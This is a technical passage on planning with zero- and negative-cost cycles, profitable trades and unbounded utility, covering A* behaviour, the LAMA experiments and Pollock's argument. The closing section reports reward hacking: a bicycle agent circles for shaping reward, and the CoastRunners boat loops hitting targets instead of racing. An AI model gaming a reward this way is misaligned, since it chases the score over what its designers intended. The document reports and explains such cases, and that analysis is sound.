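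Suppose a driver is at a junction from which going home costs 5. A scenic loop costs 3 in time and fuel, and the view is worth 10, so each loop appears to cost −7 and the driver should never go home. If the view has value only the first time, the planner needs two states for the junction, "not seen" and "seen". The first loop leads from "not seen" to "seen" at a cost of −7, and every later loop starts and ends at "seen" and costs 3. The best plan is then to drive the loop once and go home, for a total of −2. The first loop returns the driver to the same junction but in a different state, so it is not a cycle among the states.

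If the view is worth half as much each time, the first three loops cost −7, −2 and 0.5, so the driver should go round twice. The state then has to include the number of loops so far, though the planner can stop counting after two.

Unlike the other repairs, recording in the state which rewards have been collected corrects the description of the problem without changing the question. It guarantees a finite optimal plan if the goal is reachable and every cycle among the new states has a positive cost. But each view that is rewarded only once doubles the number of states, so ten such views multiply it by 1,024 and thirty by about a billion. The repair also works only if the reward can in fact be collected only once. If a depot pays the deposit on every crate, a state that records "deposit already paid" would misdescribe the depot.

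### Step limits and budgets

A step limit ends the process after a fixed number of actions. Xu and colleagues point out that the problem is still a stochastic shortest path problem if the state includes the current time step. No state can then recur, so every policy stops. If there are finitely many states and actions, a best policy therefore exists whatever the costs.

The agent can still repeat a negative-cost cycle until it reaches the limit. The table uses the loop that costs −1 and the exit that costs 5.

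| Steps allowed | If the agent has to leave in time | Total cost | If the process simply stops at the limit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 loops, then leave | −4 | 10 loops | −10 |
| 100 | 99 loops, then leave | −94 | 100 loops | −100 |
| 1,000 | 999 loops, then leave | −994 | 1,000 loops | −1,000 |

If the process stops without a penalty for not finishing, the agent never leaves. A penalty changes its last step only if it is above 6, because leaving costs 5 and gives up a gain of 1. Even then, the agent loops on every earlier step. With a zero-cost loop, a penalty above 5 is enough to make the agent leave, but it can leave at any time.

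The best policy under a step limit usually isn't stationary, because the best action in a state can depend on how many steps are left. If outcomes are certain and there is no negative cycle, a limit of n − 1 steps in a problem with n states doesn't change the lowest cost of reaching the goal. With a negative cycle, that cost depends on the limit. In the crate problem with crates at 1, the cheapest delivery costs 7 with a limit of 3 steps, 6 with a limit of 5 and −42 with a limit of 101.

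A budget limits a resource instead of the number of steps, and the state records how much is left. If the loop and the exit each use one unit of fuel and the agent has 20, it loops 19 times and then leaves, for a total of −14.

A budget works only if the harmful loop uses it up. A limit on cash wouldn't stop the driver from buying crates for 1 and handing them in for 2, because he has more cash after every round. A limit on fuel wouldn't either, because he can do this without leaving the depot. A limit on the depot's stock would stop him if returned crates don't go back on sale. With 50 crates in stock, the driver would take the detour, hand in his first crate, buy and return all 50, and then make the delivery, for a total cost of 7 − 50 = −43.

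## Zero-cost actions in planners for deterministic problems

Planners for deterministic problems usually allow zero-cost actions but not negative-cost ones. If such a problem has finitely many states and a reachable goal, a finite optimal plan exists, because removing loops from a plan never raises its cost. Zero-cost actions can still make the optimal plan very long, and they can make a planner search for a very long time before it finds any plan.

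Zero-cost actions are common. In Elevators, a set of test problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition, moving a lift has a cost, but boarding and leaving are free. Other free actions come from the way people set up a problem. In *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (2024), a learning system predicts action costs. Some predictions are negative, and the simplest fix is to set them to zero. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) describes a method for removing unnecessary actions from an existing plan. The planner goes through the plan in order and either applies each action at its usual cost or skips it for free. The skips can't continue forever, because each one moves the planner to the next position in a finite plan.

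In most problems, zero-cost actions remove a useful limit on plan length. If a known plan costs C and the minimum action cost is c_min, the limit is C/c_min actions, but Abdulaziz notes in *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) that it applies only if every cost is nonzero. With zero-cost actions, the obvious limit is the number of states minus one. Planners usually describe a state by a list of true-or-false facts, so 50 facts allow about 10^15 states. The length of the longest loop-free path is also a valid limit, but computing it is NP-hard even if the whole graph is written out.

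### When A* is certain to finish

A* is the standard algorithm for finding a cheapest plan. For each state it has found, it adds g, the cost of the cheapest known route to that state, to h, an estimate of the remaining cost. It repeatedly picks the state with the lowest sum, f = g + h. If that state is a goal, A* stops. Otherwise it expands the state, generating every state one action away. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the plan A* returns is optimal.

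In a finite problem without negative costs, A* always stops if it recognises states it has seen before. It reopens a state only after finding a strictly cheaper route there, and each state has finitely many loop-free routes. A version that doesn't check for repeated states can run forever on the one-state example with a zero-cost loop and an exit that costs 5. If h is 0, f stays at 0 however many times a path repeats the loop, so A* keeps extending that path and never selects the one through the exit, which has an f of 5.

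In *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati give two alternative conditions for problems in general: the state space is finite, or f grows without limit along every infinite path. The second condition holds if every action costs at least some fixed c_min > 0 and h is never negative. If each state also has finitely many actions and the goal can be reached at cost C*, only finitely many paths cost C* or less, so A* reaches the goal after finitely many steps. If the goal cannot be reached, A* may search an infinite space forever, whatever the actions cost.

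Zero-cost actions break the second condition. Suppose an agent can go straight to the goal at a cost of 1, or add one to a counter at no cost, any number of times. With h = 0, every state reached by counting has f = 0, while the goal has f = 1. A* therefore expands these states forever and never reaches the goal, although the optimal plan is a single action. Giving successive counts positive costs of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on wouldn't help, because their total never reaches 1. Adding 0.01 to the cost of every action would help, because A* would then reach the goal after about a hundred counts.

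### Searching among free actions

In finite problems, zero-cost actions can greatly increase the amount of search. Suppose ten passengers are waiting on the ground floor for a lift that holds all of them. Boarding and exiting cost nothing, and the trip to their floor costs 10. The best plan has 21 actions (ten boardings, one trip and ten exits) and costs 10. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of boarded passengers, and the remaining cost from each is exactly 10, so even a perfect estimate gives all 1,024 states the same f. If A* breaks ties by expanding the states it found first, it expands all of them before moving the lift and about as many again while the passengers get out. It expands about 2,000 states in total because a perfect estimate of the remaining cost doesn't show how many actions are left.

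The same thing happens on competition problems. *Improve handling of zero-cost actions* (malte, 2011), an entry in the issue tracker of the planner Fast Downward, lists runs of A* with a perfect estimate. On the first of eight Openstacks problems, A* expanded 182 states for a plan of 17 steps, and on the last, it expanded 231,069 for a plan of 41 steps. A search that went straight to the goal would have expanded one state per step. On a peg solitaire problem, the excess was small, at 15 states for 11 steps, so the excess depends on how many ways there are to combine the zero-cost actions.

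Imperfect estimates cause another problem. Fukunaga (2026) explains in "Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau" that A* has to expand every state it can reach with an f below the optimal cost, and that its rule for ties matters only among states whose f equals that cost. (This assumes that h is consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than an action's cost when the agent takes that action.) In the lift example with h at 0, all 1,024 ground-floor states have an f of 0, which is below the optimal cost of 10, so A* has to expand them all whatever rule it uses for ties.

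### What ordinary complexity theory misses

In ordinary complexity theory, deciding whether a planning problem has a plan that costs at most k is PSPACE-complete, whether or not free actions are allowed. This means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide it, and that it is as hard as any other question with that property. Aghighi and Bäckström (2015), in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, argue that this result doesn't fit practical experience, in which free actions make planning harder.

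Ordinary complexity analysis measures worst-case difficulty by the size of the whole problem. Some problems have shortest plans that are exponentially long, and these are hard even if every action costs 1. Aghighi and Bäckström instead use parameterised complexity, which treats the cost limit k separately from the problem's size n. If all costs are positive whole numbers, a plan that costs at most k has at most k actions. With 100 actions to choose from and a limit of 3, a planner has to check only about a million sequences. For any fixed k, the work is polynomial in n, though the exponent grows with k.

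Planning with positive whole-number costs is W[2]-complete. W[2] is a class of problems with a parameter k, and its hardest members probably have no algorithm that runs in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any function, n is the input size and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. Finding a plan with at most k actions is also W[2]-complete, so by this measure, planning with positive whole-number costs is no harder than planning with a limit on the number of actions.

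With free actions, the problem is para-NP-hard, which here means that it is already NP-hard for one fixed value of k. If every action is free, a plan that costs at most 0 exists exactly when any plan exists, and deciding whether any plan exists is NP-hard. A fast method for each fixed k would therefore imply that P equals NP. Fractional costs cause the same difficulty. We can find out whether a problem has a plan with at most 1,000 actions by giving every action a cost of 1/1,000 and asking for a plan that costs at most 1.

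Multiplying all costs by 1,000 would turn the fractions into whole numbers, but it would also raise the limit from 1 to 1,000, so the parameter would lose the advantage of being small.

A follow-up paper by Aghighi and Bäckström (2016), *A Multi-Parameter Complexity Analysis of Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, shows that the trouble with fractions comes from very small costs. If costs can be fractions but are all at least 1, the problem is in W[P], a class that contains W[2] but is below para-NP. With free actions and whole-number costs, the problem is again in W[2] if either the plan's length or its number of free actions is limited along with its cost. However, planners rarely have a useful limit on length in advance.

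### Experiments with cost-ordered search

The complexity results concern the hardest cases. Cushing and colleagues tested whether ordering a search by cost also hurts on more typical problems. They studied planners that look for a good plan quickly and then try to improve it.

The first example is a counter that runs from 0 to 2^k − 1 and then wraps round. The agent starts at 0 and has to reach 2^k − 2. Each step costs 1, except that crossing between 0 and the top value costs 2^(k−1). With k = 20, counting up takes 1,048,574 steps and has a total cost of 1,048,574, while counting down takes two steps and costs 524,289. A search ordered by cost takes about half a million steps upward before it tries the crossing, while a search ordered by the number of actions finds the lower-cost plan almost at once. Proving that no other plan costs less takes a long search in either case.

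Cushing and colleagues ran their main tests on LAMA, which had led the 2008 competition's track for finding low-cost plans. In one set of problems, passengers fly to a meeting point. Each flight costs 7,000 or 10,000, and boarding or leaving a plane costs 1. With eight passengers, five cities and four planes, there are about 43 million possible arrangements of the passengers for each placement of the planes. A search ordered by cost can try thousands of boardings before it tries one flight that its cost estimate didn't include. Cushing and colleagues argue that it will go through all the arrangements before trying that flight, just as it would if boarding were free.

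They compared LAMA with a version that orders its search by the estimated number of actions on a cheap path, but still uses real costs to discard plans that are no cheaper than the best one found. They made a similar comparison with a simpler planner, SapaReplan, on problems in which passengers at the two ends of a chain of cities swap places. The score for each problem is the best known cost divided by the cost of the planner's best plan, or zero if it finds none.

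| Planner and problems | Ordered by cost | Ordered by number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, flights to a meeting point | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| LAMA, Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| LAMA, Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |
| SapaReplan, two cities | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| SapaReplan, three cities | 33.3% | 43.7% |

Ordering the search by the number of actions thus gave better scores in four of the five sets. Cushing and colleagues had picked Woodworking as a likely exception because its costs vary less. The SapaReplan comparison used unequal settings, since the cost-ordered runs gave the estimate a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 2. With small weights, the cost-ordered runs found no plans, so equal settings would probably have widened the gap.

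LAMA's developers, Richter and Westphal, reported a larger test in *The LAMA Planner* (2010). They ran several versions of the planner on 270 competition problems for 30 minutes each. The version guided only by cost scored 217, and the one that ignored costs during its search scored 229. LAMA also uses landmarks, which are subgoals that every plan must achieve. Without them, the gap grew to 194 against 220, and in Elevators the cost-guided version solved 15 of 30 problems while the other solved all 30. Richter and Westphal found that the planner tried every subset of passengers before moving a lift. They also blame errors in the cost estimates and say they don't have a full explanation, so free boarding may account for only part of the gap.

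### Counting actions as well as costs

LAMA itself uses a compromise, which scored 227 in the same test. When it estimates the remaining cost, it adds one to the cost of each action. Five free actions count as 5 and two actions that cost 1 each count as 4, so the search favours the two actions, although the free ones are cheaper. This affects only the estimate, and LAMA still compares finished plans by their real costs and keeps looking for cheaper ones until its time runs out.

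A planner that must return an optimal plan can use length only to break ties. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) defines the task as finding a shortest plan among the cheapest. If costs are whole numbers and there are n states, replacing each cost c with n × c + 1 achieves this. A loop-free plan has at most n − 1 actions, so the added 1s total less than n and can't change which of two plans with different original costs is cheaper.

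The same idea can guide A*. In *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A* Algorithm*, Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt (2018) break ties by the remaining cost after adding a tiny cost to every action. They prove that if this remaining cost is exact, A* expands as few states as any tie-breaking rule allows. In the lift example with a perfect cost estimate, A* would expand 21 states instead of about 2,000. Computing the exact remaining cost is usually as hard as solving the problem, so practical versions use estimates. Their best version solved significantly more problems than the standard rule in tests that included domains with free actions. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, also improved A* by breaking ties with estimates of how many actions remain.

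None of the simpler rules in common use is clearly best. Fukunaga compares nine of them, which prefer older, newer or random states, or states with a high or low h. For every pair, he constructs some problems where the first rule expands arbitrarily many more states than the second, and others where the reverse is true. All the costs in these problems are positive, so large groups of tied states can occur without zero-cost actions.

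Breaking ties by length also helps little when some actions have costs just above zero. In the SapaReplan tests, where boarding costs 1, adding this rule to the cost-ordered search changed neither score.

### Rules that force progress

Some planners translate the question "Is there a plan with at most h steps?" into logic, give it to a general-purpose solver, and repeat with a larger h. With free actions, it is hard to know when to stop, because a longer plan might always turn out to be cheaper. Spies, You and Hayward (2019), in *Domain-Independent Cost-Optimal Planning in ASP*, solve this with two searches that run in parallel. (ASP, or answer set programming, is a logic-based method related to satisfiability solving.)

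The first search looks for the cheapest plan of each length. The second doesn't have to reach the goal, but at every step, compared with each earlier step, at least one fact must be true that was false then. This rule is safe because actions and goals in these problems only require facts to be true. If everything true now was already true at an earlier step, the planner can drop the actions in between and the rest of the plan will still work.

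Suppose the first search has found a plan that costs 20, and the second finds that any 12 steps of progress cost at least 20. No plan with 12 or more steps can then be cheaper, so the first search only has to finish checking the shorter lengths. The progress rule prevents the second search from idling at no cost, which would keep its lower limit at zero. The rule also guarantees that the planner stops even if some actions are free, since a finite problem eventually runs out of new states.

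The second search can still take too long. A hundred switches that have nothing to do with the goal can make its longest sequence 2^100 times longer, because flipping them counts as "progress". Spies and colleagues therefore built a second planner with a stricter rule, under which the flips of each switch have to make progress on their own. They conjecture, but don't prove, that this handles every problem with independent parts.

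They compared both planners' times with the published times of an earlier satisfiability-based planner, adjusted for processor speed. On an Elevators problem, the new planners took 2.1 and 2.7 seconds and the old one took 13. The new planners were faster in most domains, but in under 30 seconds the old one solved two block-stacking problems that neither new planner could solve. The tests don't separate the effect of the progress rules from that of the planners' other features.

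Abdulaziz instead calculates a safe limit on plan length before the search begins. He takes the number of actions left in a sequence after deleting as many as possible without changing the final state, and uses the largest such number over all sequences as the limit. This limit is valid because deleting actions never raises the cost. For example, if four buttons each set the same two switches to a different combination, only the last press matters and the limit is 1, while the longest loop-free path has three presses. The limit is never larger than the length of the longest loop-free path, and planners can estimate it from smaller parts of the problem. In his experiments, a satisfiability-based planner with this limit often found plans with the optimal cost. It also proved some plans optimal when a search using LM-cut, a widely used cost estimate, could not.

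## Planners whose actions gain resources

A planner that forbids negative costs can't represent a sale that leaves the agent richer. In the 1990s, researchers built planners that could represent such sales by scoring each plan partly on the resources it uses or produces. Under this scoring, a problem with a profitable trade can have no best plan, even if the agent never returns to the same state.

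### Goal value and residual utility

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed 67 papers that presented planning algorithms at three conferences between 1992 and 1996. In 55 of them, every plan that reached the goal was equally good. Haddawy and Hanks instead score a plan by how well it meets each goal and by its residual utility, which is the worth of whatever else it uses up or produces, such as time, fuel and money. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum:

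U = k₁ × U₁ + … + kₙ × Uₙ + k_R × U_R

Here U₁ to Uₙ measure how far the plan meets each of n goals, U_R is the residual utility, and the weights k determine how much of one utility the agent would give up for another. The sum assumes that the value of meeting one goal doesn't depend on how far the others are met. If two conditions are valuable only together, such as having a truck both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., they count as one goal.

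Suppose a delivery is worth 30 by noon and 10 less for each hour it is late, and money counts at face value. A toll road that costs 6 and arrives on time scores 30 − 6 = 24, while a free road that arrives an hour late scores 20. If the toll were 12, the free road would be better.

### How PYRRHUS discards unfinished plans

*Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) presents PYRRHUS, a planner that finds the best plan under a score of this kind when every action has one certain result. It starts with an empty plan and adds actions and details. For each unfinished plan, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the worth of all its completions. The upper bound depends on the earliest time the plan could meet each goal and the smallest net amount of each resource it could use. If the upper bound is below the worth of the best plan found so far, PYRRHUS discards the unfinished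 plan.

In the delivery example, suppose PYRRHUS has found the plan that scores 24. An unfinished plan that can't reach the customer before 2 p.m. is worth at most 10, even if the rest of the trip is free, so PYRRHUS can discard it. But if the truck could trade at a profit any number of times on the way, the value of the same unfinished plan would have no upper bound.

Haddawy and Hanks note in passing that residual utility can be unbounded if the agent can generate net wealth. Williamson and Hanks require residual utility to fall as the plan consumes more of a resource, but this doesn't limit how far it can rise as the plan produces more. The pruning works only if something else limits net production or its worth.

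Haddawy and Hanks report tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, each with various deadlines, resource costs and weights. Six rules for guiding the search let the planner solve all 13 efficiently when it only had to reach the goal. The same rules generally sped up the search even more when it had to find the best plan, because they led quickly to a good plan that let PYRRHUS discard many others.

The deadline also made a large difference. Finding the best plan was easier than finding any plan at all when the deadline was so early that every plan missed it, and consistently harder when it was so late that any minimal plan met it. None of the reported results concerns a trade that generates wealth.

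### A trade that earns 2 per round

Suppose an agent can buy a crate for 3 and sell it for 5 any number of times before making a delivery worth 30. The delivery ends the process and has no deadline. After k rounds, the agent has earned w = 2k. The table compares three ways of valuing this money: at face value, at face value up to a cap of 20, and by the formula 20w/(w + 20), which approaches 20 but never reaches it.

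| Rounds before the delivery | Money at face value | Money capped at 20 | Money approaching 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 90 | 210 | 50 | 48 |
| 990 | 2,010 | 50 | 49.8 |
| Trading forever | No upper limit | 20 | 20 |

If gains are counted at face value, each extra round adds 2, so no finite plan is best. This is equivalent to a negative-cost cycle, with gains in place of costs. With the cap, ten rounds followed by the delivery are worth 50, and no plan is worth more. Longer plans tie with this one, so the planner could delay the delivery forever, as it could with a zero-cost loop.

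If the value of money approaches 20 but never reaches it, every finite plan is worth less than 50, and another round of trading always improves it. Trading forever is worth only 20, so no plan is best, even though utility has an upper limit. PYRRHUS would have a finite upper bound of 50 for its unfinished plans, but it could never find a finished plan that reached this bound and ruled out the rest.

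Any positive charge per round would make the best plan finite here, because the gain from one more round after k rounds is 200/((k + 10)(k + 11)), which shrinks towards zero. With a charge of 0.5, the tenth round gains slightly more than the charge and the eleventh gains less, so the best plan trades ten times and is worth 30 + 10 − 5 = 35. If gains were counted at face value, the charge would have to be at least 2.

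A deadline on the delivery is a weaker fix than a charge, because lateness can't take away more than the delivery is worth. Suppose each round of trading earns 2 and lowers the delivery's value by 3, until that value falls from 30 to zero. At face value, the agent loses 1 in each of the first ten rounds and gains 2 in every later round. After 16 rounds it has earned 32, more than the 30 it would get by delivering immediately, and it can keep trading without further loss.

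### Profit without a cycle

If the state records how much money the agent has, a round of trading leads to a new state, in which the agent is at the same depot but has 2 more than before. The graph of states then has no profitable cycle, and forbidding repeated states would change nothing. The graph also has infinitely many states, so the earlier proof that a finite graph without harmful cycles has a cheapest plan doesn't apply.

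The planner can leave money out of the state and treat each round as a cycle with a cost of −2, but only if money counts at face value and no action depends on how much the agent has. With the cap, the agent should trade if it has earned less than 20 and deliver otherwise, so it needs to know its earnings.

In *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions*, Liu and Koenig (2005) add the agent's wealth to the state in this way, which makes the number of states infinite. For each original state, their version of value iteration stores a function that gives the state's value at every level of wealth. They show that this can be practical on a block-stacking problem with uncertain outcomes.

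*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) defines a repetition as an action or series of actions whose overall effect lowers no quantity. This is the counterpart of the profitable cycle for problems with quantities. In the simplest problems the paper studies, actions require only that no quantity be negative, so an agent that can apply a repetition once can apply it forever. For example, if the quantities are money and crates, buying a crate might change them by (−3, +1) and selling one by (+5, −1). Neither action is a repetition by itself, but the two together are, because their combined effect is (+2, 0). If the agent bought at 5 and sold at 3, the combined effect would be (−2, 0), and repeating the pair would eventually use up its money.

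The number of reachable states would be finite again if the stock of crates were limited, or if each round used up some of a limited fuel supply.

### When no algorithm can tell whether a plan exists

Quantities without an upper limit also cause a problem unrelated to profit. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with such quantities, whether a plan exists. As Helal and Lakemeyer explain, the proof uses the quantities as the registers of a simple computer that can add, subtract and compare a register with zero. True-or-false facts record which command comes next. Two registers are enough to run any computer program, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

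Helmert's proof with two quantities needs more facts for longer programs. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) shows that two quantities and one additional variable with finitely many values are enough, even if actions can only add constants and compare one quantity with a constant. The proof uses functions that treat a whole number differently depending on its remainder after division by some fixed number. A well-known example halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. For some of these functions, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers eventually lead to 1 when the function is applied repeatedly.

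Their planning problem computes such a function by adding and subtracting. To apply the example function to 5, the agent subtracts 2 twice, which leaves 1 in the first quantity and a count of 2 in the second. The extra variable records that the number is odd, since the remainder is 1. The agent then adds 2 to the first quantity, 6 for each unit of the count, and finally 1, which gives 1 + 2 + 12 + 1 = 16, or 3 × 5 + 1. The goal is to have 1 in the first quantity and 0 in the second, so a plan exists exactly when applying the function repeatedly eventually gives 1.

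Helal and Lakemeyer prove that the extra variable is essential. With only two quantities, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. It divides the possible pairs of numbers into finitely many regions, and the same actions are available throughout each region. It tracks evenly spaced series of states rather than single states, so it can handle infinitely many at once. The question is also decidable with one quantity, but not with three. *An Analysis of the Decidability and Complexity of Numeric Additive Planning* (2024) shows more generally that planning is decidable whenever one can calculate how many times each action has to be repeated.

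An undecidable planning problem may still have a finite best plan. A planner that tries all plans in order of length will find a plan if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't. If every action has at least some fixed positive cost, the cost of a known plan limits how long a cheaper one can be, but this limit disappears when some actions bring gains, because a longer plan may be more profitable.

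### Paying for each goal once

Benton, Do and Kambhampati describe net-benefit planning, in which goals are optional. Each goal has a utility, each action has a cost, and the planner maximises the total utility of the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. A plan that achieves a goal, undoes it and achieves it again gets the utility only once.

Suppose there are three possible deliveries, worth 8, 6 and 3, and every action costs at least 1. No plan can earn more than 17, and doing nothing has a net benefit of 0, so no plan with more than 17 actions can be the best. If some actions are free but there are finitely many states, a finite best plan still exists, because removing loops from a plan doesn't change which goals it has achieved at the end.

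This works because the costs can't be negative and each goal counts only once. If selling a crate still had a cost of −5, the planner could keep lowering the total cost by repeating the profitable trade. The planner could instead treat "has sold a crate" as a goal worth 2, but this would be wrong if a hundred sales actually earn 200, because the goal would still add only 2.

A finite best plan can still be hard to find. Aghighi and Bäckström prove that net-benefit planning is para-NP-hard even when all costs and utilities are positive whole numbers, whereas cost-optimal planning under the same restriction is only W[2]-complete. A low cost limit keeps a plan short, but a low net-benefit target doesn't, because a plan with a net benefit of 1 may cost 1,000 and yield a utility of 1,001.

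### Finite utility when the agent cares about risk

So far, money has lost value as the agent earned more, but outcomes have been certain. When outcomes are uncertain, a utility function also expresses the agent's attitude to risk. In another paper from 2005, *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, Liu and Koenig ask when the best expected utility is finite. They calculate the expected utility of the total reward after T steps and then let T grow.

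If utility is just the total reward, two known conditions are enough. Every policy must have a finite expected sum of gains, ignoring losses, and at least one policy must have a finite expected sum of losses, ignoring gains. With other utility functions, these conditions may not be enough.

Suppose each attempt to reach a goal costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The agent reaches the goal with probability one, at an expected cost of 2. Let the utility of a total reward w be −(1/2)^w, so that each unit of cost makes the utility twice as negative. The agent first succeeds on attempt t with probability (1/2)^t, and its total reward is then −t, which has utility −2^t. Each t therefore contributes −1 to the expected utility, so the sum over all t is minus infinity.

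If each attempt costs 2, the expected utility is also minus infinity, so the two policies tie under this criterion even though the second is worse for any given number of attempts. A proper policy with a finite expected cost can therefore have an expected utility of minus infinity.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly the chance of failure shrinks. For the office robot whose attempts cost 1 and fail 10% of the time, each further attempt doubles the harm but is only a tenth as likely, so the expected utility is a finite −2.25. If each attempt cost 4, each further one would multiply the harm by 16, and the expected utility would again be minus infinity.

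Liu and Koenig's conditions therefore depend on how fast the utility can grow or fall. The table gives their main results for problems with both gains and losses.

| Utility function | Condition, for every policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has an upper and a lower limit | The expected sum of gains or that of losses is finite | Every stationary policy has a finite expected utility |
| Changes at most in proportion to the total reward | The same | Every stationary policy has a definite expected utility, which may be infinite |
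| Changes at most exponentially | Gains alone and losses alone both have a finite expected exponential utility | Every stationary policy has a finite expected utility |
| Any that never falls as the reward rises | Either total gains or total losses have a fixed limit on every run | Every policy has a definite expected utility, which may be infinite |

Liu and Koenig conjecture that the results for stationary policies extend to all policies. This matters because the best policy may not be stationary when utility isn't linear. This can happen with the trader whose money is capped at 20 if the state doesn't record the trader's earnings.

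The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Liu and Koenig give the example of a loop with alternating rewards of 2 and −1. The gains and losses each add up to infinity when summed separately, which violates the condition in the first two rows, but the running total still goes to plus infinity.

A finite best expected utility doesn't guarantee a finite best plan, as in the earlier example of the trader whose money approaches a worth of 20. Risk aversion can also rule out a finite best plan. If an agent's utility is −(1/2)^w, it rises towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so the agent would always prefer one more round of risk-free trading before the delivery.

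### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

The examples so far need a gain that the agent can repeat. In *Against Optimality*, John Pollock, a philosopher who also worked on artificial reasoning, argues that an agent with many different goals has no optimal plan even without a repeatable gain. He has in mind agents such as a planetary rover that keeps learning about its surroundings and taking on new goals. Such an agent can't replan its whole future after every discovery, so it makes local plans, which are small plans for particular purposes.

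His example is an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering it to office 2 is worth 8. If recharging the robot's battery is worth 5, delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 13, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, but adding another useful job to the office 2 plan could beat that. If there is always another job worth adding, there is always a better plan. A rule that lets the robot adopt a plan only if no other plan is better would then forbid every plan.

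Pollock rejects the possible objection that delivering a document and recharging a battery are two separate plans. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so the best plan is to make two trips. A ban on plans that combine separate jobs would exclude this plan too.

The argument depends on an endless supply of jobs that are worth more than they cost. If the robot's only jobs are the delivery and recharging, the best plan is to deliver to office 1 and recharge. Net-benefit planners also work with a fixed list of goals. Pollock accepts that optimal plans can exist in such limited settings and mentions a mail-delivery robot as a possible case.

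One of his own examples shows how large such a setting can be. An agent has 300 chances to press buttons that remove 300 blocks from a table. Each press costs $2, and each removed block earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy, and a press removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. Pollock estimates that a complete policy would have to cover more than 10^744 states of knowledge, but people quickly see that the best plan is to press each button once. Its expected profit is 300 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 − 2) = $15,900. Even unlimited presses could not raise the profit indefinitely, because each block can earn $100 only once.

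Pollock also considers universal plans, which specify what the agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Nobody can improve a universal plan by adding a job at the end, so his argument about rivals doesn't apply to them. He rejects universal plans because they are impossible to compute. An agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90.

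But this shows only that the agent can't find the best universal plan, which may still exist. An agent that can take at most a fixed number of steps, with finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, has finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them has the highest expected value. For such an agent, Pollock's claim that no plan is optimal holds for local plans, but an optimal universal plan exists even though the agent can't compute it. An agent with no limit on its lifetime may have no optimal universal plan either, as the trading example shows.

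Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, compares master plans. A master plan combines all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent adopts a new plan if adding it raises the expected value of the master plan, allowing for how the plans affect one another. In the office example, the robot can adopt the delivery to office 1 first and add recharging later. The robot doesn't have to show that no better master plan exists, so this approach doesn't imply that it may never adopt any plan.

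But a master plan can be extended as easily as a local one, and comparing expected values doesn't tell the agent when to stop. Suppose the trader starts with a master plan containing only the delivery, worth 30. Adding one round of trading before the delivery raises the plan's value to 32, a second round raises it to 34, and so on. Each change passes Pollock's test, but an agent that keeps making such changes never gets to the delivery. If money is capped at 20, the tenth round is the last that improves the master plan.

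## Loops that earn reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. It aims to maximize the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor slightly below one. Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so the policy with the highest total reward has the lowest total cost, and a loop with a positive net reward is a negative-cost cycle.

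These loops often come from a bonus meant to help the agent learn. If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

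Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and 40 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns 40. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000, which the circling agent matches after 25 laps. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) calls this the issue of positive reward cycles. A penalty of 1 for each metre away from the goal would make every lap worth zero.

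OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

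The points for hitting targets were part of the game's own score and weren't added by OpenAI, although DeepMind (2020) treats them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. A similar record removed the loop for the driver on the scenic road, but recording in the state which targets the boat has hit wouldn't remove this loop, because the targets reappear.

### Bonuses that cancel around every loop

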